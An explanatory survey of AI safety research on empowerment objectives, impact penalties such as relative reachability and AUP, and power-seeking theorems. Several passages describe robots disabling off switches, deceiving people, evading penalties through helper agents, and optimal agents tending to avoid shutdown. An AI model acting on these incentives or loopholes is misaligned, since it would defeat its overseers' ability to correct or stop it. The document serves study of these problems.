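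This protection has limits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formulas from axioms and works out when the robot may take away someone's last choice. Suppose three people have two options each. In the simplest version, the robot may leave one of them with a single option if this gives the other two five options each, because the sum falls from 1.5 (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) to 1.4 (1 + 1/5 + 1/5). A parameter ξ controls how strongly the objective protects the weakest. It is 1 in the simplest version, and would have to be about 10 to guarantee that no gain to a thousand people with two options each could justify taking away one person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights.

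The robot also maximises only softly, choosing better plans more often than worse ones but not always the best. They argue that any measure of power will leave out something important, and that pushing the measure to its limit could make whatever it leaves out very bad. In their 2025 experiment, the robot was 32 times as likely to choose a plan as an alternative with twice the long-term disempowerment. This randomness limits over-optimisation, but it also means the robot sometimes chooses a plan it rates as worse.

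### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several simple situations. If it can decide how many options to offer a person, it limits the number, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 options.

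The formula also implies that a person choosing from those 19 options would get the one they wanted only about 53 per cent of the time. With five options they would get it 83 per cent of the time. The metric still rates the longer menu higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.8, though many people would prefer the shorter one. Raising ζ to about 5 would reduce the number of options the metric rates highest to five, so the designer's choice of ζ largely determines what counts as too many options.

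In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys an order. If people give the wrong order one time in ten and lose little by waiting, the robot should ask once. Asking raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, after a small deduction for delay. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not account for mistakes.

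They also argue that the robot will eventually obey, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order. This partly addresses the case of the hovering lander, because a copilot that never allowed a landing would make that goal unreachable. The argument is strong with only two possible goals, as in their model. But if landing is one of a hundred goals that the player can reach with certainty, ruling it out lowers W by less than 0.02 bits, and the robot might accept that loss to keep the other 99 open for longer.

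Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a person from their goal. The robot wasn't given this goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help. But the simulation included only one person, so it didn't test the rule for protecting the weakest.

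Heitzig and Potham's analysis of off switches is less reassuring. A robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because destroying a helpful robot would permanently reduce what people can do. If the robot is helpful enough, it may disable the pause button too. They say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power. But the robot judges this using its own model of the world. If that model is wrong, people may need to destroy the robot because of it, but the same error could lead the robot to disable the destroy button.

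The robot might also deceive people about one another. If wrongly expecting others to cooperate made everyone cooperate more, these false beliefs could help them reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot expects, which would also encourage it to share what it knows. The robot may also gain more power than it gives, for example if it does scientific research for people and only it can understand and use some of the results.

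### Open problems with the metric

No one has yet tested the objective in a large setting with real people, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways to break it. They warn that errors in training could give the robot a convenient but false model, in which people are better at reaching their goals than they are. The robot would then calculate that it had empowered them when it hadn't. The metric also doesn't specify who counts as human, and neither did Cannell's proposal.

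Pain also remains a problem, because the formula can include being free of pain as a goal but gives it no more weight than any other. If a person could choose independently whether to be in pain and which of two colours to paint their door, losing either choice would lower their measured empowerment by one bit.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those more weight. The possibilities range from a robot that learns nothing and treats all goals alike to an ordinary assistant that tries to infer what a person wants. Someone would have to choose how fast the robot learns and forgets. If it learned quickly, it would soon give relief from pain more weight than the colour of a door, but it could also neglect goals that people had not yet shown signs of having.

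## Penalising impact by measuring lost options or lost structure

A robot that tries to enlarge people's options needs a model of what people can do. A more modest approach is to give the robot an ordinary task and penalise it for changing the world more than the task requires. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but they would also have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot might damage.

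An impact penalty tries to cover all of these at once:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the actual state from a baseline state).

The baseline is the state that designers compare the outcome with, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The weight β determines which changes are worth making. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent. With a suitable β, the robot would break eggs for the large reward of an omelette, but it would not break a vase to save a second or two by walking through it.

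Amodei and colleagues expected most unplanned changes to be bad, because the present state of a room often reflects what people want. They also hoped to keep a robot out of positions where it could easily do damage, such as being in a room full of delicate electronics with a bucket of water, even if it had no plans for the water. They therefore suggested penalising the robot's empowerment, which is the most information its actions can carry about its later states.

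"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that penalising empowerment would not quite work as a way to limit impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot one bit of empowerment, no more than a light switch does. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at its maximum, although the notes may affect nobody. The penalty can also reward damage, such as "destroying a vase in order to remove the option to break it" later.

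Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a door to a desk. The straight route takes one move and breaks a vase, while the route through a side aisle takes two moves and leaves the vase whole. The robot can be in three places and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes six states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all six states within three moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. After the vase breaks, the robot can reach only three, so its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. A robot penalised for empowerment therefore has a reason to break the vase even if it gains nothing from taking the shorter route.

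Reversing the penalty so that it applies to losses of empowerment protects this vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions the related idea of penalising only the destructive or irreversible part of empowerment. But empowerment depends on how many states the robot can reach, not which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, put a vase there instead, and have as much empowerment as before. If it then destroyed the vase and brought in something else, the penalty might again be zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that a small change to the designer's arbitrary choice of horizon can make empowerment jump.

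### A world in which the machine never started

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes a penalty meant to restrain even a superintelligent machine. The machine maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The paper puts an upper limit on u but none on R, so that making more paperclips, for example, can't offset an enormous impact.

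Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the machine on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the starting signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The machine then compares its forecasts of the future with and without the signal getting through.

A future with the machine on will never match one with it off atom for atom, so the comparison uses a long list of facts, called "twenty billion questions". The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change that switching the machine on makes to the probability of any particular set of answers. If one set has a 2 per cent chance with the machine off and a 7 per cent chance with it on, R is at least 0.05. None of these facts matters much in itself, but the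 hope is that a machine can't take over the world without affecting some of them.

Because the machine compares forecasts, it isn't penalised for effects that nobody could have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine it making breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and goes on to decide a close election. The machine isn't penalised for changing the result, because the breakfast hardly changed anyone's forecast of it.

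Setting μ is harder. The designers could start with a huge value, at which the machine does nothing, and lower it until the machine does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might make no difference before the next one releases a dangerous machine. There may be no value at which the machine is both useful and safe, because people would talk about anything it visibly did, and the talk alone could affect economic policy or the development of AI.

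They therefore looked for ways to permit one chosen effect. Suppose someone has to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One machine, Alice, supplies the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, supplies the vertical one. Each machine's goal covers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser lacks a coordinate and misses, so each machine can give the right answer and still count its impact as low. Because both are actually on, the laser deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if the machines can move around and see each other working, because each then has to find another explanation for what it sees.

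Armstrong and Levinstein also list problems they had not solved. The machine calculates R from its own forecasts, so it could change the penalty by changing how it forecasts. Many low-impact machines might together have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein could patch this problem by making each machine indifferent to the others, but they had no proof that this would leave no other problems.

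### Relative reachability and AUP in one room

Twenty billion questions require somebody to choose the questions. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, replaced the list with the states that the robot can still reach. They write R(x; y) for how easily the robot can get from state x to state y. In the simplest, undiscounted version, R is the chance of ever getting there under the best policy. With s as the actual state and s′ as the baseline, the relative reachability penalty is

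d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. A state adds to the penalty only if the robot has made it harder to reach.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which it never actually pursues. They use these to measure how an action would change its ability to pursue other goals:

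R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / Σ Q_i(s,∅).

Q_i(s,a) is the robot's Q-value for action a if its reward were R_i. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight. The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

We can work out both penalties for the room with the desk. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives the robot a point for each step the vase is whole, and another gives it a point for each step it stands at the door. Each step of delay multiplies a point's value by 0.9, so a point on every step forever is worth 10.

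| First move from the door | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Value of vase goal | Value of door goal | AUP penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Straight to the desk | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| Into the aisle | 6 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The second move, from the aisle to the desk, adds nothing to either penalty. If the parcel is worth 10 when the robot delivers it on the first move and 9 on the second, either penalty makes the robot take the aisle once the penalty's weight exceeds 2. AUP also slightly penalises walking away from the door, although the robot could walk back, so with λ above 180 the AUP robot never sets off. The relative reachability robot still delivers the parcel through the aisle however high the penalty's weight is, because undiscounted reachability penalises only what the robot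 can't undo.

Earlier methods checked only whether the robot could return to the baseline state. They give any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to correct this, and in their examples it does, but the correction weakens as the damage grows. If a room holds many vases, breaking the first one puts half of all the states out of reach and adds a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, the third 0.125, and the total never exceeds 1. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one. AUP's penalty would grow in proportion to the number of broken vases if each vase had its own auxiliary goal, but then somebody has to list the vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and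 learning the weights from people, which also reintroduces human judgement.

Turner and colleagues avoided the list by choosing the auxiliary rewards at random. They reasoned that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In their small test worlds, five random rewards were enough.

### What to compare with

Choosing the baseline against which to measure impact is harder than the formulas suggest. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalises changes that would happen without the AI, such as clocks ticking and people eating. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. A robot that had to keep the world as it found it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible.

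The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted, removes this motive to interfere but creates a motive to undo good work. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the rescued vase counts as a difference from the baseline, and the penalty applies at every step. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A medical robot with the same penalty would have a reason to let a patient die after curing them, if the patient would have died without it.

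Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalised for the rescue only once, when it happens, and gains nothing by reversing it. But a vase placed on the belt is still whole one step later. To detect delayed damage, the robot has to compare two simulated futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

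Doing nothing is not always safe, either. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash in this baseline would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent driving it is not penalised for spilling coffee itself. A baseline of following the road would work better, but choosing it requires knowing that the task is driving.

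Krakovna returned to the problem in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A robot should sometimes undo what it did. Suppose it opens a window to reach a ladder, and rain begins to blow in. The stepwise baseline penalised the robot for opening the window, but the open window is now part of the baseline, so the robot incurs no penalty for standing still while the carpet gets wet. Under AUP, closing the window may even incur a new penalty, because it changes what will happen to the carpet. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task or a side effect, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

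### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first tests used worlds of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three measures of distance. Relative reachability and AUP passed the sushi, vase and box tests with the stepwise baseline. In the box test, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the robot has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. The older measure, which depends only on whether the baseline is still reachable, failed the box test with every baseline.

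Turner and colleagues ran five tests. A robot had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. It also had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and leave alone a pallet that was on its way to someone.

| Robot | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
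| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The last row shows why AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that expects people to switch it off expects to lose the ability to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly all goals, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on every change can also stop the robot from improving things. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains too, so the table is better evidence about the effect of these choices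 than about the difference between measuring states and measuring goals.

The AUP robot in the third row also had a perfect model of its small world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without rollouts, disabled the off switch. When the weight λ was above 1, the learning version never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and its chance to pursue any auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weight, β, for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. That score already took the side effect into account, so designers who don't know what might go wrong wouldn't have it.

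*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of one colour. Its side effects are the changes it causes in patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward. The paper called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

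Half a year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random, trained a neural network to compress each view into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column covers a cruder penalty on every cell that differs from its starting state.

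| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | AUP's reward | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
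| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

The crude penalty limits side effects well when nothing else in the world moves, because the agent then causes almost every change to a cell. AUP is worth its extra complexity in the last task, where the world changes by itself, but it was still sensitive to the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues normally raised λ to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

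"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" suggests that one arbitrary goal was enough to limit side effects because destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to reach. That is plausible for the Game of Life, but a penalty based on one arbitrary goal might not reflect the loss of a person's privacy or a friendship, because many goals for a robot don't involve either.

### Handing the work to a second machine

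AUP measures what the robot itself could do, so a robot may escape the penalty by having something else act. Armstrong gives an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot builds a second robot and programs it to wait for two turns, then act freely. Building it incurs no penalty, because the second robot would still be waiting while the first went off to pursue the auxiliary goal, so the first could pursue that goal as well as before. From then on, the first robot does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares the first robot's action with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

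Inaction rollouts and the plain inaction baseline make this harder, and the second robot has to accept some restrictions. Armstrong still found that the second robot could often gain power that the first could not have gained without a penalty. Even without a second robot, a robot can avoid the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it could do later. For example, if it disables its own steering, it can drive past a button it would otherwise have to avoid, because it can no longer turn and press the button.

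The loophole does less harm to relative reachability, which penalises a robot for becoming too weak to reach states. Building a helper does not let the robot become weaker without being penalised. AUP is also meant to stop a robot from becoming too strong, and a helper defeats this half of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions are about the world, not the robot's abilities, so a helper that changes the answers raises the penalty as much as the robot would by changing them itself.

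One reader concluded that the penalty fails because it treats a helper the robot builds the same as a human being. If it penalised the robot for every ability that other agents gained, the robot would have a reason to stop people from getting better at things. The reader thought a robust measure would have to include facts about the specific environment, much as people consider a child's age before deciding who is responsible for a vase the child broke. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. Results in SafeLife support the claim about scaling, but they don't test the helper problem because nothing in SafeLife could build a helper.

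A robot can also keep its own options while taking away someone else's. If it locks a person in a room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, because it can let them out at any time. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore measures no loss. Yang and colleagues make the same objection in their study of bystanders. A state can remain reachable only because someone else brings it about, so measured reachability does not change even though the bystander's own actions have lost their influence.

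### A penalty on lost logical depth

Someone who cares more about structure than options could put logical depth into the same formula. The robot would lose points whenever the world's depth fell below the baseline. Unlike reachability, this penalty doesn't depend on what the robot can do, so neither a helper nor a locked door would affect it directly. But copies and fragments keep nearly all the depth of the whole, so the robot could destroy an enormous amount with little penalty.

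Suppose a library holds 10,000 different books, none of which exists anywhere else. Suppose also that the biological and cultural history behind them takes 10¹⁵ steps to simulate, and that writing each book adds another million. On a serial machine, the books together add 10¹⁰ steps, so the robot could reduce the world's logical depth by at most one part in 100,000 by burning the library. On a parallel machine, which simulates the writing of all the books at the same time, the reduction would be at most a million steps, or one part in a billion. If other libraries held copies, there would be no reduction on either machine.

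Killing most of a population would incur about as small a penalty, since the survivors would keep nearly all of the shared depth. If β were high enough to protect one person, the robot could hardly do anything, since any action that briefly slowed a long process anywhere could incur an equally large penalty.

The inaction baseline doesn't help, because a world left alone becomes deeper only slowly. If depth had grown at a constant rate over the roughly four billion years of life on Earth, a robot that froze all human activity for a century would leave the world short of the baseline by only one part in 40 million. The robot could also offset the damage. It could burn the library, use a serial machine to run a pointless calculation of 10¹⁰ steps that has no shortcut, and store the output. The slow growth law means the robot would have to run the whole calculation, but a fast computer could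 finish it in seconds.

Relative depth would close this last loophole. The penalty would then be the depth of the baseline world relative to the actual one, which is the computing time needed to rebuild what is missing using what is left. The output of a pointless calculation would not reduce the penalty for destroying a book, because it does not help to rewrite the book. The penalty for burning the last copy of a novel would be the computing time needed to write it again, and burning one copy of a thousand would carry no penalty. This is a sensible way to treat books, but it is still badly wrong for people, because it ignores the accidental part of their memories.

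This version detects one loss that relative reachability misses. Suppose the robot deletes the only file of a novel but keeps a keyboard. Reachability is defined using the best policy for each state, and some sequence of keystrokes would retype the novel. The state in which the file exists therefore still counts as reachable, although nobody knows which keys to press. Relative depth detects the loss if writing the novel took work that has no shortcut. Relative reachability does better if the robot fells every oak in a forest and keeps one acorn. Relative depth barely changes, but discounted reachability falls because a new forest takes a century to grow.

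### Successors in 2026

The most direct successor to AUP drops the requirement that the auxiliary goals be goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, define the penalty as

Δ(s,a) = Σ |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing, and each q_i is any rule that gives an action a number. It could be a Q-value, as in AUP, or a score from a small language model that looks for one kind of harm. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. The scorers need not agree on what is good. An action becomes expensive when their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

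Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight while the agent works, which addresses the guesswork that troubled Armstrong and Levinstein. After each action, somebody or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by the rule

λ(new) = λ(old) + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. They prove that, if the default never does harm and every other action has a penalty above zero, the average loss over the first n actions is at most

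α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ is 2 and λ₀ is 0, the bound after 1,000 actions is 0.05 + 21/1,000, or 7.1 per cent, and it approaches 5 per cent as the agent continues. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They compared the method with ordinary AUP in a grid where an agent walks towards a goal among animals, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The table gives the results for 70 steps in each season, with λ fixed at 0.2 for AUP and a target of harm on 22.5 per cent of steps for the new method.

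| Season and method | Animals harmed | Longest wait in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed weight | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, adjusted weight | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, fixed weight | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, adjusted weight | 55 | 12 | 36 |

In winter, the adjusted weight led the agent to explore more and do more harm, which Overman and Bayati defend as the right trade. Over the two seasons, the agent harmed 116 animals with the adjusted weight and 107 with the fixed one, so the example shows that the method adapts but doesn't show that it protects animals better.

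They acknowledge that the method controls a long-run average and suits rare catastrophes poorly. Raising λ after an irreversible disaster cannot undo it. The proof also assumes that someone can see each loss soon after it happens and knows a harmless default. AUP was meant to work without a definition of harm, but the new method needs one to measure the losses, and a poor definition weakens its guarantee.

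*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) departs further from AUP, which it describes as protecting the agent's own options. Its constraint rules out actions that would unacceptably harm the people they affect, and the agent pursues its own objective among the actions that remain. This deals with the locked room, provided the constraint counts being locked in as harm. Impact penalties instead weigh harm against the task, so a large enough task reward can outweigh any amount of harm unless the designers cap the reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein did.

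A baseline can also help people judge how bad an outcome is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call the value of the world without the agent the baseline value. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below this baseline, but they describe this as "hardly catastrophic". To measure how far below is catastrophic, they add orthogonal value, which is the value to people of a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. Breaking a vase might lower the world's value to 99.9, whereas a robot that lowers it to 10 has undone nine tenths of what made the world good for people.

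Marklund and colleagues choose as the unrelated course of events the one whose probabilities have the shortest description, such as one in which every arrangement of matter is equally likely at each step. Description length defines a world that nobody has shaped or adapted to, but the numbers from 0 to 100 still have to come from human preferences.

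## Counting options and valuing them: the goal of preserving optionality

In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach, and the simplest form of relative reachability measures how many states an action makes unreachable. Both count each state as one option, even if nobody would want it or it barely differs from another. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how much freedom people have. They call the set of things a person could choose an opportunity set, or a menu.

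Standard economic theory values a menu by the worth of its best option, not by the number of options. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that, on this theory, a shopper would be no worse off if everything in the shops disappeared except what they were going to buy anyway. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the same theory, her options are worth the same whether she picks it from a wide range of careers or has no other career open to her.

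### A theorem that leaves only counting

In 1990, two economists tried to rank menus by the freedom they offer and nothing else. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

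They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by the number of options.

Four options, a, b, c and d, are enough to show how the proof works. By the first axiom, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. In the same way, {b} equals {d}, and adding c makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, and similar swaps connect any other two pairs. By the second axiom, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, and therefore more than any pair. The same argument extends to larger menus, one option at a time.

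Foster weakens the axioms to find out which matters most. If the axioms require only that adding a second option doesn't reduce freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, which rates all menus as equal. If, in addition, the third axiom applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of five, a menu of six hundred options offers no more freedom than a menu of five. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so the axiom about single options matters most.

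That axiom is also the hardest to accept, since it makes a life sentence and a dream job equal if each is the only option. Sen's best-known example compares two menus of three options, where every option on the first is better than every option on the second, whatever the person turns out to prefer, yet the menus are equal by count. Sen thinks that how much freedom a menu offers depends partly on what the options are worth. Foster answers that counting makes sense only when people know nothing about the quality of the options, and that they usually know something.

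The same objection applies to empowerment. A prisoner who can walk to any of 64 spots in a yard has an empowerment of 6 bits, while a free person choosing among 32 cities has 5 bits if each city counts as one state.

### Flexibility as the expected value of the best option

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, had already offered another reason to want a long menu, which is that people don't know what they will want later. The value of a menu A is then

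V(A) = Σ pᵢ × max uᵢ(x),

where pᵢ is the chance that the person will turn out to have preference i, uᵢ(x) is the worth of option x under that preference, and the maximum is over the options in A.

Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for next week and is equally likely to want meat or fish. They can choose a grill that serves three steaks or a bistro that serves one slightly worse steak and a good sole.

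| Restaurant | Dishes | Best dish if the diner wants meat | Best dish if the diner wants fish | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grill | 3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Bistro | 2 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Although the grill has more dishes, the bistro gives the diner more flexibility. The grill's two extra steaks add nothing, because the diner would never order them. But if the chance of wanting meat rises above eight in nine, the grill becomes the better choice.

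Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking of menus meets two conditions chooses as if they used a formula like this one. First, they must never rank a menu below a smaller menu contained in it. Second, if adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them must still not improve it after other options have been added. Many different lists of possible preferences can explain the same choices, so watching someone choose between restaurants doesn't reveal which tastes they think they might have.

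*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved this problem by considering a richer set of choices. It also dropped Kreps's rule that a longer menu is never worse, so its theory allows for a preference for commitment. For example, a diner who wants to lose weight may prefer a restaurant without a dessert trolley. An assistant that treats every lost option as a harm, like the copilot that hovered instead of landing, doesn't allow for this preference.

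The economist Kenneth Arrow later used the expected value of the best option as a measure of freedom. Foster notes that this measure can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count when every possible preference is equally likely. Suppose each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of n options is then n/(n + 1), which depends only on the number of options. Adding a second option raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.17, while adding the hundredth raises it by about 0.0001.

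Counting options therefore amounts to assuming that people are equally likely to want each one, for example that the prisoner is as likely to want to be in the north-east corner of the yard as in Paris.

### POWER and the power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the same idea for a machine that acts over time. They define the power of a machine in state s as

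POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over a range of reward functions R. V\*(s) is the most reward the machine could collect from s onwards if R were its goal, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the machine already is, which it can't change. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

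V\*(s) is the value of the best thing the machine could do, so POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula. Reward functions take the place of the diner's possible tastes, and courses of action take the place of dishes. (AUP penalises changes in much the same quantity for a few chosen goals.)

If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down for good has a POWER of 1/2. One that can settle in whichever of two states is better has a POWER of 2/3. One that can stay in its present state or visit another, but must return on the next step, has a POWER of 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

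The paper's theorems are about what such a machine would do under most goals. Suppose it can go left, where it shuts down permanently, or right, where it can settle in any of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end points, and each is a different reward function. The highest reward goes to one of the rooms in 18 of them and to shutdown in the other 6. A machine that maximises its long-run average reward therefore goes right under three quarters of these reward functions.

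Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If any reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for one particular room produces a function that makes going right best. Each function that favours shutdown produces a different function that favours going right, so functions that favour going right are at least as common.

The paper defines "most" by taking any reward function and considering all the functions that result from reshuffling its rewards among the states. If the futures open to the machine after one action include a copy of those open to it after another, then, under certain conditions, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across those functions. It also leads to more POWER than the second at least as often as it leads to less. The requirements on the environment are looser for machines that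 maximise long-run average reward, and such machines tend to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it best to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in worlds with a finite number of states that the machine can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. They acknowledge that "most" gives equal weight to every reshuffled reward function, whereas developers try to choose a good one. In one of their examples, gaining POWER is a detour and is not the best plan for most goals.

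The result also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Suppose the machine at the fork can choose the colour of its standby light as it shuts down, and a designer counts each of five colours as a separate state. There are now eight end points, and shutting down in some colour is best for five eighths of the reshuffled functions. Shutting down is now best for most goals, even though nothing important about the machine has changed.

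Despite these limits, the theorems help explain why options might work as a proxy for value, since more options are useful for a wide range of goals. They also show why it matters whose options a machine preserves. A machine that preserves its own options has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Turner and colleagues say nobody yet formally understands when a machine that seeks POWER will take power away from others.

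### Giving more weight to options that differ

The grill's three steaks count as three options, though they are nearly the same dinner. Some economists have tried to correct for this by measuring how much the options differ.

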